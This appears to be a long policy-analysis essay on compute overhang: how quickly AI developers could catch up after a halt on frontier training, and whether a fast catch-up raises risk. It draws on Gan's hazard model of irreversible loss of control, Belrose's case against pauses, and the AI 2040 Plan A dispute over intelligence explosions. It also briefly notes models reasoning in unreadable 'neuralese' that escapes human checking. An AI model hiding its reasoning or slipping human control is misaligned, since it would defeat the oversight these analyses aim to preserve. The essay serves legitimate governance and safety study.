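L × e^(g(D − L))

A longer training run does more computation but starts with older technology. The best length is L = 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware performance per dollar. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold per dollar, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, so L is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch AI's central estimate, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster progress shortens the best run, so if g doubled during a catch-up, L would fall to a little over four months.

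A developer could also use its new compute to train a series of ever larger models in the first year, rather than one enormous model. With 16 times the old computing rate, roughly what three years of growth would provide, a run that once took 90 days would take under six, and a run ten times as large would take eight weeks. The developer would still have to train the models one after another if each was meant to inform the next, and it would need time between them for testing and the later stages of training.

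Developers can restart quickly after a short stop. OpenAI resumed reinforcement-learning training of its frontier models on 1 October 2026, 11 days after pausing it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The company spent the pause fixing security weaknesses, and its staff, chips and software were still in place. A developer returning after several years would have to deal with new chips, new colleagues and a much larger cluster.

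### Experiments that depend on one another

Most research compute outside final training runs goes to experiments at different scales, synthetic data (training text that existing models write) and models that the company never releases. Many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, and a bigger cluster can finish each one sooner, but people still need time to read each result and decide what to try next.

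Economists who model AI research include diminishing returns to compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles its pace. On that assumption, 16 times the compute would make research four times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several inputs that could hold research back, including human labour, compute for experiments, compute for training and data. If AI agents can do only some of the work, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. The dispute over an intelligence explosion is partly about how far AI systems might remove that limit.

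*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests that most of this research could continue during a halt on the largest runs. Researchers would therefore end the halt with many methods that had worked on small models, but they would not know which ones still worked on models ten or a hundred times as large. Finding out would take a series of increasingly large tests, which they could not begin until the halt ended.

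Companies behind the frontier can often skip such tests, because they can learn what worked for the leaders from publications and rumours, or train on the output of the leading models. Denain and Wu therefore expected these companies to put more of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. Without one family of video models, the share MiniMax put into final runs would be about 12%, close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether Denain and Wu were right. After a worldwide halt, the first developer to pass the old frontier would have no leader to copy, but developers behind that frontier could reach it by copying much faster than the leaders could move beyond it.

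### Experience with large runs

Very large training runs go wrong in ways that small ones do not. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults accounted for about 78% of the unexpected ones. Automated systems handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required significant human intervention. Meta could build those systems because it knew what to expect. If a cluster had ten times as many components and each failed at the same rate, something would interrupt the run about every 20 minutes.

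New chips bring problems of their own. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a model with 102 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 60 machines with Nvidia's B200 chips. Some of the software did not yet work with the chips, and throughput on the team's measure fell by 22% when the team went from 16 machines to 60, until further tuning recovered it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the Apertus project, a training campaign on the Alps supercomputer. Once the software was correct and fast, the engineers' main difficulty was keeping runs on up to 4,096 chips stable for weeks or months, and they developed much of their method for that during the campaign.

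GPT-4.5 is the best-documented attempt at a tenfold jump by a leading lab. ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* (2025), a secondary account, reports that development took two years. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team spent a long time tracking down a rare bug in a basic summing operation that gave wrong results without any error message. By the end, the team could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people. Asked what the next tenfold jump would need, OpenAI's Amin Tootoonchian first named fault tolerance, the ability of a run to continue when parts of it fail.

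If every tenfold increase in training compute took two years, developers would never catch up, because compute has been growing faster than that. But they spent part of the two years waiting for clusters and building software to connect them, and they could do much of that during a halt. If the rules capped only the total operations in a run, developers could also test a whole new cluster for a few days at a time without exceeding the limit. These tests would reveal most software bugs and bad network connections, but not the faults that appear only after weeks. A cap on cluster size would rule out such tests.

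### Revenue from each generation

Developers have raised the money for each generation of models largely on the promise of the previous one. ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users after 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, as Epoch AI recounts. According to Epoch AI's analysis of lead times, investors would rather fund a tenfold scale-up and see what the resulting model earns before deciding on the next one than fund a thousandfold scale-up at once. They lose far less this way if the returns disappoint.

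Developers could earn money from existing models during a halt, but investors would begin to learn what a much better model would earn only after the first new model reached customers. How much this matters depends on the cost of the first run. After three years of growth at 2.5-fold a year, the largest possible run would use about 16 times as much compute as the previous record. If performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, a dollar would buy about 3.3 times as much compute, so the run would cost only about five times as much as the old record run. Investors already accept increases of that size in a single stage, and the developer might already own many of the chips.

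After ten years, the same growth rates would imply 9,500 times the compute at about 177 times the old cost. No investor would fund that all at once, and investors would probably not have paid for all those chips to begin with. Governments might be less willing to wait for staged investment. Epoch AI notes that political will and heavy upfront spending, as in the Manhattan Project, could shorten the process.

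### Which bottlenecks a developer can clear in advance

The table assumes that the halt ends completely.

| Bottleneck | Typical time | Can developers clear it during the halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, power and chip deliveries | 6 months to 3 years | Yes, unless the halt covers construction or chips |
| New chip factories | 4–5 years | Only in a long halt that leaves chip production alone |
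| Small experiments | Continuous | Yes, unless the halt covers capability research |
| Experiments above the permitted size | Months each, partly in sequence | No |
| The first larger training run | About 3–9 months | No |
| Experience of long runs on a larger cluster | Unknown, possibly a year or more | Partly, through short rehearsals if the rules allow them |
| Evidence of what a better model earns | Months after release | No |

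The waits a developer can clear in advance are mostly the longest ones. The rest would take months each, though some would overlap. A developer therefore could not catch up fully on the first day, but one that prepared well could still progress faster than the old rate. These waits suggest that catching up would take months or a few years, but this is a guess, because nobody has restarted frontier training after a long halt.

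### Heninger's search for overhang in other technologies

In a survey for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for catch-up growth in other technologies that had paused and restarted. He examined several hundred graphs from 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological progress and from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them tracking a technology's cost and output over time. He looked for a clear upward trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. He counted a graph with that shape as overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the growth afterwards. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

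Heninger's closest match was the land speed record. Cars set new records steadily until 1939, when the Second World War shifted industry to other work. Nobody broke the record again until 1947, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. In the meantime engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the earlier trend before another pause. Heninger adds that nobody had much reason to spend money on breaking the record, so people in a more important field might have adopted the new technology sooner.

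The graphs for optical cables and particle accelerators look more like the pattern Heninger was looking for, but they fail his test because the pauses had no outside cause. Progress in optical cables slowed because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, and particle accelerators improved in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, was a pause with an outside cause. Industrial methods improved a great deal in those years, so producers might have been able to make alcohol more cheaply once the ban ended. Heninger could find no good figures on production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

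He cites nuclear power as evidence that people do not expect overhang in other technologies. Reactors became cheaper to build in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules might cut costs by a factor of ten, back to 1960s levels. Nobody claims that looser rules would make reactors about a million times cheaper, as they would be if the earlier trend had continued to the present.

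A reader then suggested looking at warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and carriers of the leading naval powers, and when the treaty system ended in 1936 they began building again. Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show overhang for the United States navy between the wars and perhaps for Italy's, but not for any other great power. After talking to the naval-history blogger behind Naval Gazing, he decided not to trust the figures. They mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and in places they seemed wrong by a factor of ten. He also doubted that a navy's size is a good measure of technology, since it depends mostly on how threatened a country feels and how much it spends. Another reader estimated that American carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World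 War. One reply is that the country was at war and would have built carriers with or without an earlier treaty.

Heninger concluded that catch-up growth is at least uncommon and that AI progress after a ban would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. Besides doubting demand for chips, he argued that a ban would dispel the excitement that brings investors and talented people into a field. Investors might return quickly, but people who had built careers elsewhere would not.

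His survey is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest. Most technologies in the databases never had a pause imposed from outside, so they could not have shown overhang even if the effect is real. He describes only a handful that did have such a pause. One shows partial catch-up, the naval figures are unreliable, and the Prohibition figures do not measure what he wanted to know.

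A reader of the survey on AI Impacts' blog raised what is probably the main objection. Progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, so little accumulates when that research stops, but AI may be limited by compute, "which will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI." The land speed record supports this objection, because the missing component also came from an industry that had other customers and kept improving its product. Forecasts such as that of Whitfill and colleagues support it too, since in them progress slows in proportion to any slowdown in compute growth.

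AI fits neither pattern exactly. Record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, but AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips, so a halt could also slow progress in chips. AI also needs research of its own, though a halt on only the largest training runs would leave most of that research and much of the demand for chips in place. A narrow halt would therefore resemble the land speed record more than nuclear power, whose industry shrank and lost skills, while a broad, long halt would make AI more like nuclear power.

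### Halts of six months, three years and ten years

Six months of growth at the rates used above would multiply effective compute by 2.7, which is less than half a step of capability. The largest run would need only about 1.6 times the old compute, well within what engineers already know how to handle. Developers might regain the trend within six months to a year, at 1.5 to 2 times the old pace. The snap-back model is roughly right here, but the jump is too small to matter much unless, at the time of the halt, half a step was the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one.

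The overhang argument best fits a three-year halt on the largest runs. Builders would have time to finish data centres that they had not started when the halt began, and the chip industry and most experienced staff would still be there. Developers would have to move to runs about 16 times as large as any before, probably with one or two intermediate models on the way. If that took one to two years, progress would be 2.5 to 4 times as fast as before the halt. If a strict halt had slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, it would be 2 to 3 times as fast. If labs had kept training at the old record size throughout, and so had already used the better methods, it would be 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast.

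After a ten-year halt, how quickly developers could resume would depend almost entirely on whether factories had kept making chips that can train frontier models. If factories had stopped, as under the hardwired pause, most of the old chips would have worn out by the end. Developers would have to wait for factories to switch back to these chips and make enough of them, which could take years, and few of their engineers would ever have trained a frontier model. Progress might then resume at its old rate or more slowly.

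If chip production continues, the full trend would still be out of reach because of the costs described above. But a developer could make a very large jump without returning to the trend or finding better methods. If performance per dollar rose by 35% to 49% a year, the same budget would buy 20 to 54 times as much compute as before the halt. Developers would probably scale up in stages over several years, and each stage could be a larger increase than any AI developers have made before.

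## Whether fast catch-up is more dangerous than steady progress

Developers who catch up after a halt pass through the same levels of capability as they would have without one, but later and faster. The faster pace is worse if people need time at each level to make the next one safe, but better if much of the danger comes from time spent with powerful models.

### What people learn from each generation of models

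Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, depends on a feedback loop. Researchers see how a model behaves, correct it and check the result. During a halt, they can test ideas only on old models. If capabilities then jump, they have less time to run the loop on models that could do serious harm. When progress is gradual, each model is only modestly more capable than the last, so developers can use well-tested models to help align new ones.

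Belrose thinks nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, and that even a partly sudden advance is significantly riskier than a smooth one. She points out that Yudkowsky and Soares also see the danger in having only one chance to get a powerful system right. They conclude that nobody should build such a system for now, but Belrose wants developers to keep the steps small.

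Belrose's evidence about halts comes from the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general AI system to study, so they worked mostly on theory. She calls this period the last "pause" and thinks it produced very little, or even misled the field. But researchers in a halt today would have models far more capable than GPT-3, so the poor results before 2020 are weak evidence about how research would go on capable models that had stopped improving.

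Models might keep improving during a halt. Belrose notes that cheaper chips let an existing model try many answers, compare them and check its own work. Researchers would therefore see some new behaviour before the halt ended, but the public would be exposed to it too.

Her estimate of the overhang counts only hardware. She expects chip performance per dollar to double every 2.5 years, for a 16-fold gain after ten years. But she also argues that progress is slow by default because each increase in compute brings a smaller gain in capability. A 16-fold gain adds only about 1.2 steps of capability, so her overhang argument also depends on better methods and growth in spending.

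In his models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers can examine the real system. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, then returns to its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow. These assumptions support Belrose's claim that researchers learn more from stronger AI systems. They also imply diminishing returns from studying any single generation, so researchers would learn less from ten years with one generation than from ten years spread over several.

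Society also has to adapt to new models, a problem that Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire discusses but Belrose's essay does not. A halt would give schools, courts and regulators more time to deal with existing models, but they would have less time with each model that came afterwards. Suppose a legislature needs two years to respond to a new kind of harm. If developers progressed at 2.5 times the old pace, as in a two-year catch-up after a three-year halt, they would make two years of ordinary progress in under ten months. The legislature might still be debating the first harm when the next one arrived.

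### Time gained and time lost

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, replies to this line of argument. It calls the delay a first-order effect of a pause and the faster rebound a second-order effect. It grants that second-order effects are sometimes larger, but argues that people should assume they aren't until they have examined the details.

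The essay starts from a simple version of the opposing case, in which capability either rises by one point a year for ten years, or stays at zero for nine years and rises by ten points in the tenth. The smooth path looks better because researchers spend more time with stronger models. But the comparison assumes that danger begins at ten points, rather than at two or seven. It also assumes that developers would gain all ten points in the final year, and that what researchers learn from models below the dangerous level still applies above it.

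The second assumption is probably false. Like Heninger, the essay predicts that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that drives progress, and it adds that some of the work has to be done in sequence. This objection is again stronger against broad halts than against halts on only the largest training runs.

The first assumption matters in a different way. If nobody knows which level is dangerous, a pause clearly helps if developers would otherwise have reached that level during it. A three-year pause delays a disaster that would have come in the second year, however fast progress is afterward. It has no comparable benefit if dangerous systems are twenty years away.

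The essay's author accepts that an overhang could lose time if developers used it up in months, or perhaps a year, when the same progress would otherwise have taken a couple of years, but thinks this is unlikely. After a three-year halt on only the largest runs, though, progress would be 2.5 to 4 times as fast as before, according to the estimates in the previous section. Two years of ordinary progress would then take six to ten months, which is within the range that the author concedes would be harmful.

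Suppose a halt lasts three years, and the dangerous range of capabilities begins one year of ordinary progress beyond the level where the halt starts and ends three years beyond it.

| | No halt | Catch-up at 2.5 times the old pace | Catch-up at 4 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers enter the dangerous stretch | Year 1 | Year 3.4 | Year 3.25 |
| Developers leave it | Year 3 | Year 4.2 | Year 3.75 |
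| Time with weaker models first | 1 year | 3.4 years | 3.25 years |
| Time within the stretch | 2 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |

With the slower catch-up, researchers gain 2.4 years with weaker models and lose 1.2 years with models in the dangerous stretch. The halt helps if they learn more than half as much from a year with weaker models as from a year with models in that stretch. With the faster catch-up, they have to learn about two-thirds as much. Belrose would probably say they learn less than that, and people who think today's alignment methods carry over well to stronger systems would say they learn more.

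The position of the stretch also matters. In the first catch-up, developers return to the trend after covering five years of ordinary progress. If danger begins beyond that point, they will be moving at the old pace when they reach it, and the halt won't reduce the time researchers have with dangerous models. If the halt instead begins just below the dangerous level, developers will cover the whole stretch during the catch-up.

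### A pause during which compute keeps growing

The comparison so far counts only time for research, but time spent with a powerful AI model can itself be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, includes both kinds of danger, and in one version of the paper's model the overhang makes the world safer.

Gan models a lab as it progresses from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. A capability index F tracks this progress from 0 to 1, which takes the lab 18 months at full speed. A pause stops the lab's capability research, but its compute keeps growing.

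The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan assumes a 75% probability at full speed, which corresponds to an H of 1.386. In Gan's scenario, state hazard (from time spent at each level) and step hazard (from each advance) each make up half of the total.

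The effect of a pause follows in four steps:

1. Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a 12-month pause.
2. Research speed rises with the square root of compute. The lab therefore resumes at twice the speed it would have had at that level without the pause.
3. It also crosses every later level faster. The advantage shrinks as the lab goes on, because the unpaused lab would have been adding compute too. By the end, the lab is 1.35 times as fast as it would have been.
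4. It covers the whole distance in about 11.2 months instead of 18, and finishes only 5.2 months late. It spends less time with each of the more dangerous models.

To isolate this effect, Gan first assumes that safety research teaches nothing at all. The change in cumulative hazard is then

ΔH = δ × h(F\*) − ∫ h(F) × t₀′(F) × C / (e^(γt₀(F)) + C) dF

with the integral running from F\* to 1, and with

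C = e^(γz) × (e^(γδ) − 1)

The symbols are:

- δ is the length of the pause in months, and z is the month in which it starts.
- F\* is the capability of the model that the lab holds during the pause.
- h(F) is the state hazard per month of a model with capability F.
- t₀(F) is the month in which the lab would reach F at full speed, and t₀′(F) is the time it would spend there per unit of capability.
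- γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed that comes from growth in compute, about 0.058.
- C measures the research capacity that the lab gives up by pausing. The fraction containing it is the share of the time at each later level that the lab saves through faster progress.

The first term is the exposure while waiting, and the integral is the exposure avoided after the lab resumes. Step hazard does not appear because the lab covers the same distance with or without the pause. For a 12-month pause at the start, C equals 1, and the lab spends half as much time at the first level and about 26% less at the last.

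The first model in the scenario has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so 12 months of waiting add 0.0282 to cumulative hazard. Faster progress afterwards subtracts 0.201, for a net reduction of 0.173. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%. In this version of the model, the pause helps only because of the compute overhang, and if compute did not grow during the pause, waiting would only add risk.

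Whether the pause helps depends on when it starts. A model held later in the period is more dangerous, while the saving from pausing changes much less. By month 12.8, the held model has about 9.5 times the state hazard of the first one, and the risk from holding it equals the saving, so a 12-month pause that starts later raises the risk. If the period took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a pause at the start would lower the probability by 2.30 points, and a pause starting after month 30 would not help.

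The result also depends on danger rising steeply with capability. If every model had the same state hazard, waiting would add 12 months of exposure and save only 6.8 months afterwards, so the pause would raise the risk. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the upper half of the capability range, which the lab crosses in the last three months. Shortening those months therefore reduces risk by more than a long wait with a weak model adds. The wait would be more dangerous if, as Belrose expects, existing models became more capable while nobody trained new ones, but their average hazard over the 12 months would have to be about seven times as high to cancel the reduction in risk.

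All of these numbers rest on judgment rather than measurement. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project. The equal split between state and step hazard, the growth in compute and the response of research to compute are illustrative values. Gan cites much lower estimates of the danger. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and AI researchers gave median answers of 5% to 10% in surveys. With a full-speed probability of 25% and everything else unchanged, the equation would give a fall of about 2.7 points instead of 4.72.

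### What happens when safety research works

Assuming that labs learn nothing from safety research excludes the benefit that supporters of a pause care most about. It also excludes the harm that worries Belrose, which is that labs learn less when they hurry.

In Gan's main scenario, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later model. A month of this research at the lab's usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan derives this rate from another AI Futures Project judgment, that a strict regime of safety assessments would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The same equations allow for different amounts of learning while the lab waits. The table assumes that the lab pauses for 12 months at the start, then returns to capability research with all the accumulated compute.

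| What safety research achieves | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause, usual rate of learning | 75% |
| Pause, and research never teaches anything | 70% |
| Pause that teaches nothing, then the usual rate | 87% |
| Pause at 37% of the usual rate, then the usual rate | 75% |
| Usual rate during the pause and afterwards | 52% |
| Pause at 2.16 times the usual rate, then the usual rate | 20% |

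Gan reports the 70% figure and, for a pause that starts at month 1.5, the 20% figure. The other pause results are calculations from Gan's equations and parameters.

The 87% figure is for the case Belrose fears, in which the lab learns nothing from the old model and then rushes through the new ones. It reaches the last model with 6.8 fewer months of useful safety research than it would have without a pause, which makes that model about 1.8 times as dangerous. This extra danger is much greater than the reduction in danger from faster progress, even though compute grows exactly as before.

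The pause lowers the risk if a month of research on the old model reduces later danger by more than 37% of what a month of research during normal progress would. Moving all the capability researchers' compute to safety work makes this threshold easier to pass, and in Gan's scenario it more than doubles the rate of learning. The threshold would be higher if lessons from early models lost their value as capability rose.

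Gan tests a version of that problem in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of any knowledge is lost as capability rises from 0 to 1. If the lab returns to its old pace after the pause instead of catching up, a pause at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 44.8 percentage points. The best time to start moves to month 9.2, when the pause lowers the probability by 47.9 points. Waiting helps noticeably only when the two changes are combined. If safety research becomes three times as productive but all knowledge carries over, it is still best to pause at the start. If half of the knowledge is lost but productivity stays the same, the best start is month 2.1, and the gain from waiting is negligible. A 12-month pause lowers the risk in every version.

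That does not completely answer Belrose, because progress might not return to its old pace if a halt ended suddenly. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The large benefits Gan calculates follow partly from the AI Futures Project's judgment, which already assumes that extra time is useful. The calculation is better evidence of which quantity matters than of how large it is.

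In Bostrom's models, the best time to pause is later still, once the lab has the system it intends to deploy. In Gan's model, that would usually be too late. When the lab learns at its usual rate, even a short pause raises the risk if it starts after month 15.9. The results differ because Bostrom assumes a burst of very fast learning when the system arrives, while Gan assumes a constant rate. If there is such a burst, the extra exposure might be worth accepting.

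### If danger rises faster than speed

The result also depends on how step hazard changes with speed. This assumption decides the result when people learn nothing from research, and it matters in the other cases too. Gan assumes step hazard is proportional to speed, so moving faster leaves the total unchanged. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose work Gan cites for this accounting, consider the case in which step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, so faster progress adds to the total.

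Suppose a lab covers a certain distance in 12 months at its old pace. State hazard is 0.005 a month, and step hazard at the old pace is 0.01 a month. Cumulative hazard is 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18. If the lab covers the same distance in six months, the state hazard falls to 0.03, but the step hazard depends on how danger responds to speed:

| How step hazard per month responds to doubled speed | Step hazard over six months | State hazard over six months | Total |
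|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles (proportional) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Rises 2.8-fold (speed to the power 1.5) | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Quadruples (speed squared) | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Going faster is safer in the first case and more dangerous in the other two. In this example, the result changes when the power is about 1.3.

The same change can reverse the benefit of Gan's 12-month pause at the start, again assuming that nothing is learned from research. If step hazard rises with the nth power of the lab's speed relative to its full-speed pace at the same level, the pause stops helping when n is about 1.6. When n is 2, the pause raises the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.72.

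There are reasons to expect a power greater than 1. Some safety tests take a fixed amount of time because people have to use a model for weeks before they notice its faults. A lab moving at twice the speed may start training the next model before it has finished testing the last one, and so build the same fault into both. Several unfamiliar changes can also arrive together, making it harder to trace a problem to its cause. Lost learning time has a similar effect, but the 87% case above already includes it, so combining the two calculations could count it twice.

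There are also reasons to expect a power close to 1. If a new model's danger depends mainly on what it can do, arriving sooner does not make the model itself more dangerous. Developers who finish tests quickly, with many people and AI systems working at once, might lose little by moving faster. They could use a larger stock of compute to run more tests as well as to train larger models.

Nobody has data that could establish what power of speed the danger grows with, since no catastrophe of this kind has happened. The power could also change with speed. A 20% increase might be almost harmless, while a fivefold increase might leave no time for any test before the next model was ready. A changing power fits Belrose's worry better than a constant one, and it makes how long the catch-up takes more important than how much progress it covers. Three years of accumulated progress could be made up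 in ten years at 1.3 times the old pace, which would add little danger of this kind, or in six months at seven times the old pace, which could add a great deal.

### Why pausing only software could raise the maximum speed

The calculations above treat the catch-up as something that ends when developers return to the old trend. An intelligence explosion could make progress much faster than that, and a halt could affect its speed even if the halt had ended years before. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, an early contribution to the debate on pausing AI, models this possibility. It tracks three overhangs:

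- The investment overhang is how much more developers could spend on a training run.
- The hardware overhang is how much more compute each dollar could buy with better chips.
- The software overhang is how much more capability each unit of compute could yield with better methods, or in other words the algorithmic efficiency that researchers have not yet found.

The model treats each one as a fixed pool that developers use up over time. Overhang has a different meaning here than it has had so far, because the pools include improvements nobody has made yet. Capability is the sum of what developers have drawn from the three pools, counted in factors of ten. An intelligence explosion begins when the sum reaches a fixed threshold, at which AI could do more than 90% of mental work.

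Because the threshold is fixed, developers who draw less from one pool must draw more from the others to reach it. Suppose a halt on algorithmic research leaves algorithmic efficiency at the start of the explosion 100 times lower than it would otherwise have been. Developers then need 100 times as much compute to reach the threshold, and they reach it later. But when the explosion starts, software can still improve by an extra factor of 100.

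That matters because developers can use the software pool fastest. Building chips and data centres takes months even if AI systems do all the planning, whereas AI researchers can start testing better methods at once. A larger supercomputer would also provide more of these researchers, because it can run more copies of the AI system it trained as soon as training ends. In the model, the rate at which software improves rises with the fourth root of investment in training. If developers reached the threshold by spending 100 times as much, they would have a larger software pool left and would use it about 3.2 times as fast.

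The post's numerical examples model developers using up the investment pool three times as fast before the explosion, rather than a software pause. The maximum speed of progress rises from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year without the effect of extra copies, and from 24 to 52 with it. The author expects a pause that mainly slows software to have similar effects, because it also leaves more of the software pool for later. The author calls the results illustrative, having set some parameters arbitrarily and chosen others so that the explosion would start close to 2040. The results can support the direction of the effect but not its size.

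One commenter objected that the investment pool grows instead of staying fixed. It doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on AI chips, so waiting also leaves more unused money and hardware for the explosion. This makes the model less favourable to any delay and weakens the post's claim that higher spending now would make the explosion faster.

In this model, a halt can slow or speed up the advance after the threshold, depending on what it covers. If a rule caps the largest training runs but researchers keep finding better methods, they use up more of the software pool before the threshold. The remaining advance then depends more on spending and chips, which take longer to use. A ban on algorithmic research that leaves spending and chip production alone keeps more of the software pool for after the threshold, so the advance is faster. But the model assumes a ten-month delay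 before developers can use more investment. If chips had piled up during the halt and data centres were ready, that delay would be much shorter, and a cap on training runs would give less protection than the model implies.

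## A slowdown that keeps adding chips: the dispute over the AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, has proposed a slowdown that deliberately lets chips accumulate. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which governments follow the group's advice. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" so that developing superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of one year. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, told Lawfare that superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the story, and would have arrived in 2030 if companies had gone as fast as they could.

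AI 2040 accepts that the added chips would make a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. The plan and its critics disagree about whether anyone could get rid of the chips in time.

### What the plan allows and forbids

To prevent an intelligence explosion, Plan A would bar companies from letting AI systems do AI research at full speed. Companies could look for better algorithms but would have to publish them, and a consortium of governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. Chip production, data-centre construction and larger training runs would continue, so capabilities would keep rising, mainly through hardware. In the mid-2030s, once AI outperformed top human experts, the signatories would pause for as long as safety researchers needed.

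The plan adds chips for two main reasons. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a co-author of the plan, explains that algorithms leak to secret projects, while governments can watch and guard chips. Extra chips would also let developers use methods that are safer but less efficient. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, which people can check. Future designs might reason in internal numbers that nobody can read (researchers call this "neuralese"), because doing so takes less compute. Under the plan, governments could ban such designs and make up for the lost efficiency with more chips. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview from late July 2026, Kokotajlo adds that new kinds of design are more likely to defeat existing safety techniques than larger versions of familiar ones.

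One of the plan's authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.7% a year, or 19% over the first three years. Most of the risk would then fall in the later years, when there would be far more chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also gives a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force the signatories to act. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt anything like the plan at 5% to 20%, and he cites a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do.

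*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* opposes stopping AI development altogether mainly because treaties may not last. It gives the example of the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after thirty years. If a complete halt ended the same way, the race to superintelligence would begin again, perhaps in worse conditions. But Plan A could also fall apart, leaving many more chips than a halt that also covered chip production.

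### How much faster an explosion would be

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this objection in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares the new data centres to buildings that people construct inside a city to study a fire outside its gates. The buildings help them study the fire, but they are made of dry tinder, so the fire will spread much faster if it gets in.

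His calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own figures. In the plan, the world's stock of compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which is about fivefold a year. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Three years at 0.7 give about two orders of magnitude, so compute is about 100 times as large by the start of 2033.
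2. One more year at 0.7 and six at about 0.2 give roughly two more, so by 2040 compute has grown by a further 100 times, or 10,000 times in all.
3. Each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.
4. A breakdown in 2033 therefore makes the explosion 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and a breakdown in 2040 makes it 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast.

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

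The third step matters most. It is equivalent to assuming that speed rises with compute to the power 0.7. Gan's model of a pause uses a power of 0.5, the square root. The illustrative model of backfire risks uses a power of 0.25, the fourth root, which describes a somewhat different relationship but can serve as a low case.

| How speed rises with compute | Explosion after a 2033 breakdown | Explosion after a 2040 breakdown |
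|---|---|---|
| Fivefold per tenfold increase | 25 times as fast: 15 days | 625 times as fast: 14 hours |
| Square root | 10 times as fast: 5 weeks | 100 times as fast: under 4 days |
| Fourth root | 3 times as fast: 4 months | 10 times as fast: 5 weeks |

Kokotajlo's own rough figure for 2033 is about a month, close to the square-root case.

The table probably overstates the later speed-ups, because some experiments must wait for the results of others, however many chips there are. If a tenth of the year went on such waiting, the explosion would take about 50 days after a 2033 breakdown and 37 days after a 2040 one, even if the fivefold rule held for everything else. If waiting took up only a fiftieth of the year, the explosion would take 22 days after a 2033 breakdown and 8 days after a 2040 one. The fivefold rule may be reasonable for one tenfold increase but badly wrong for four in a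 row.

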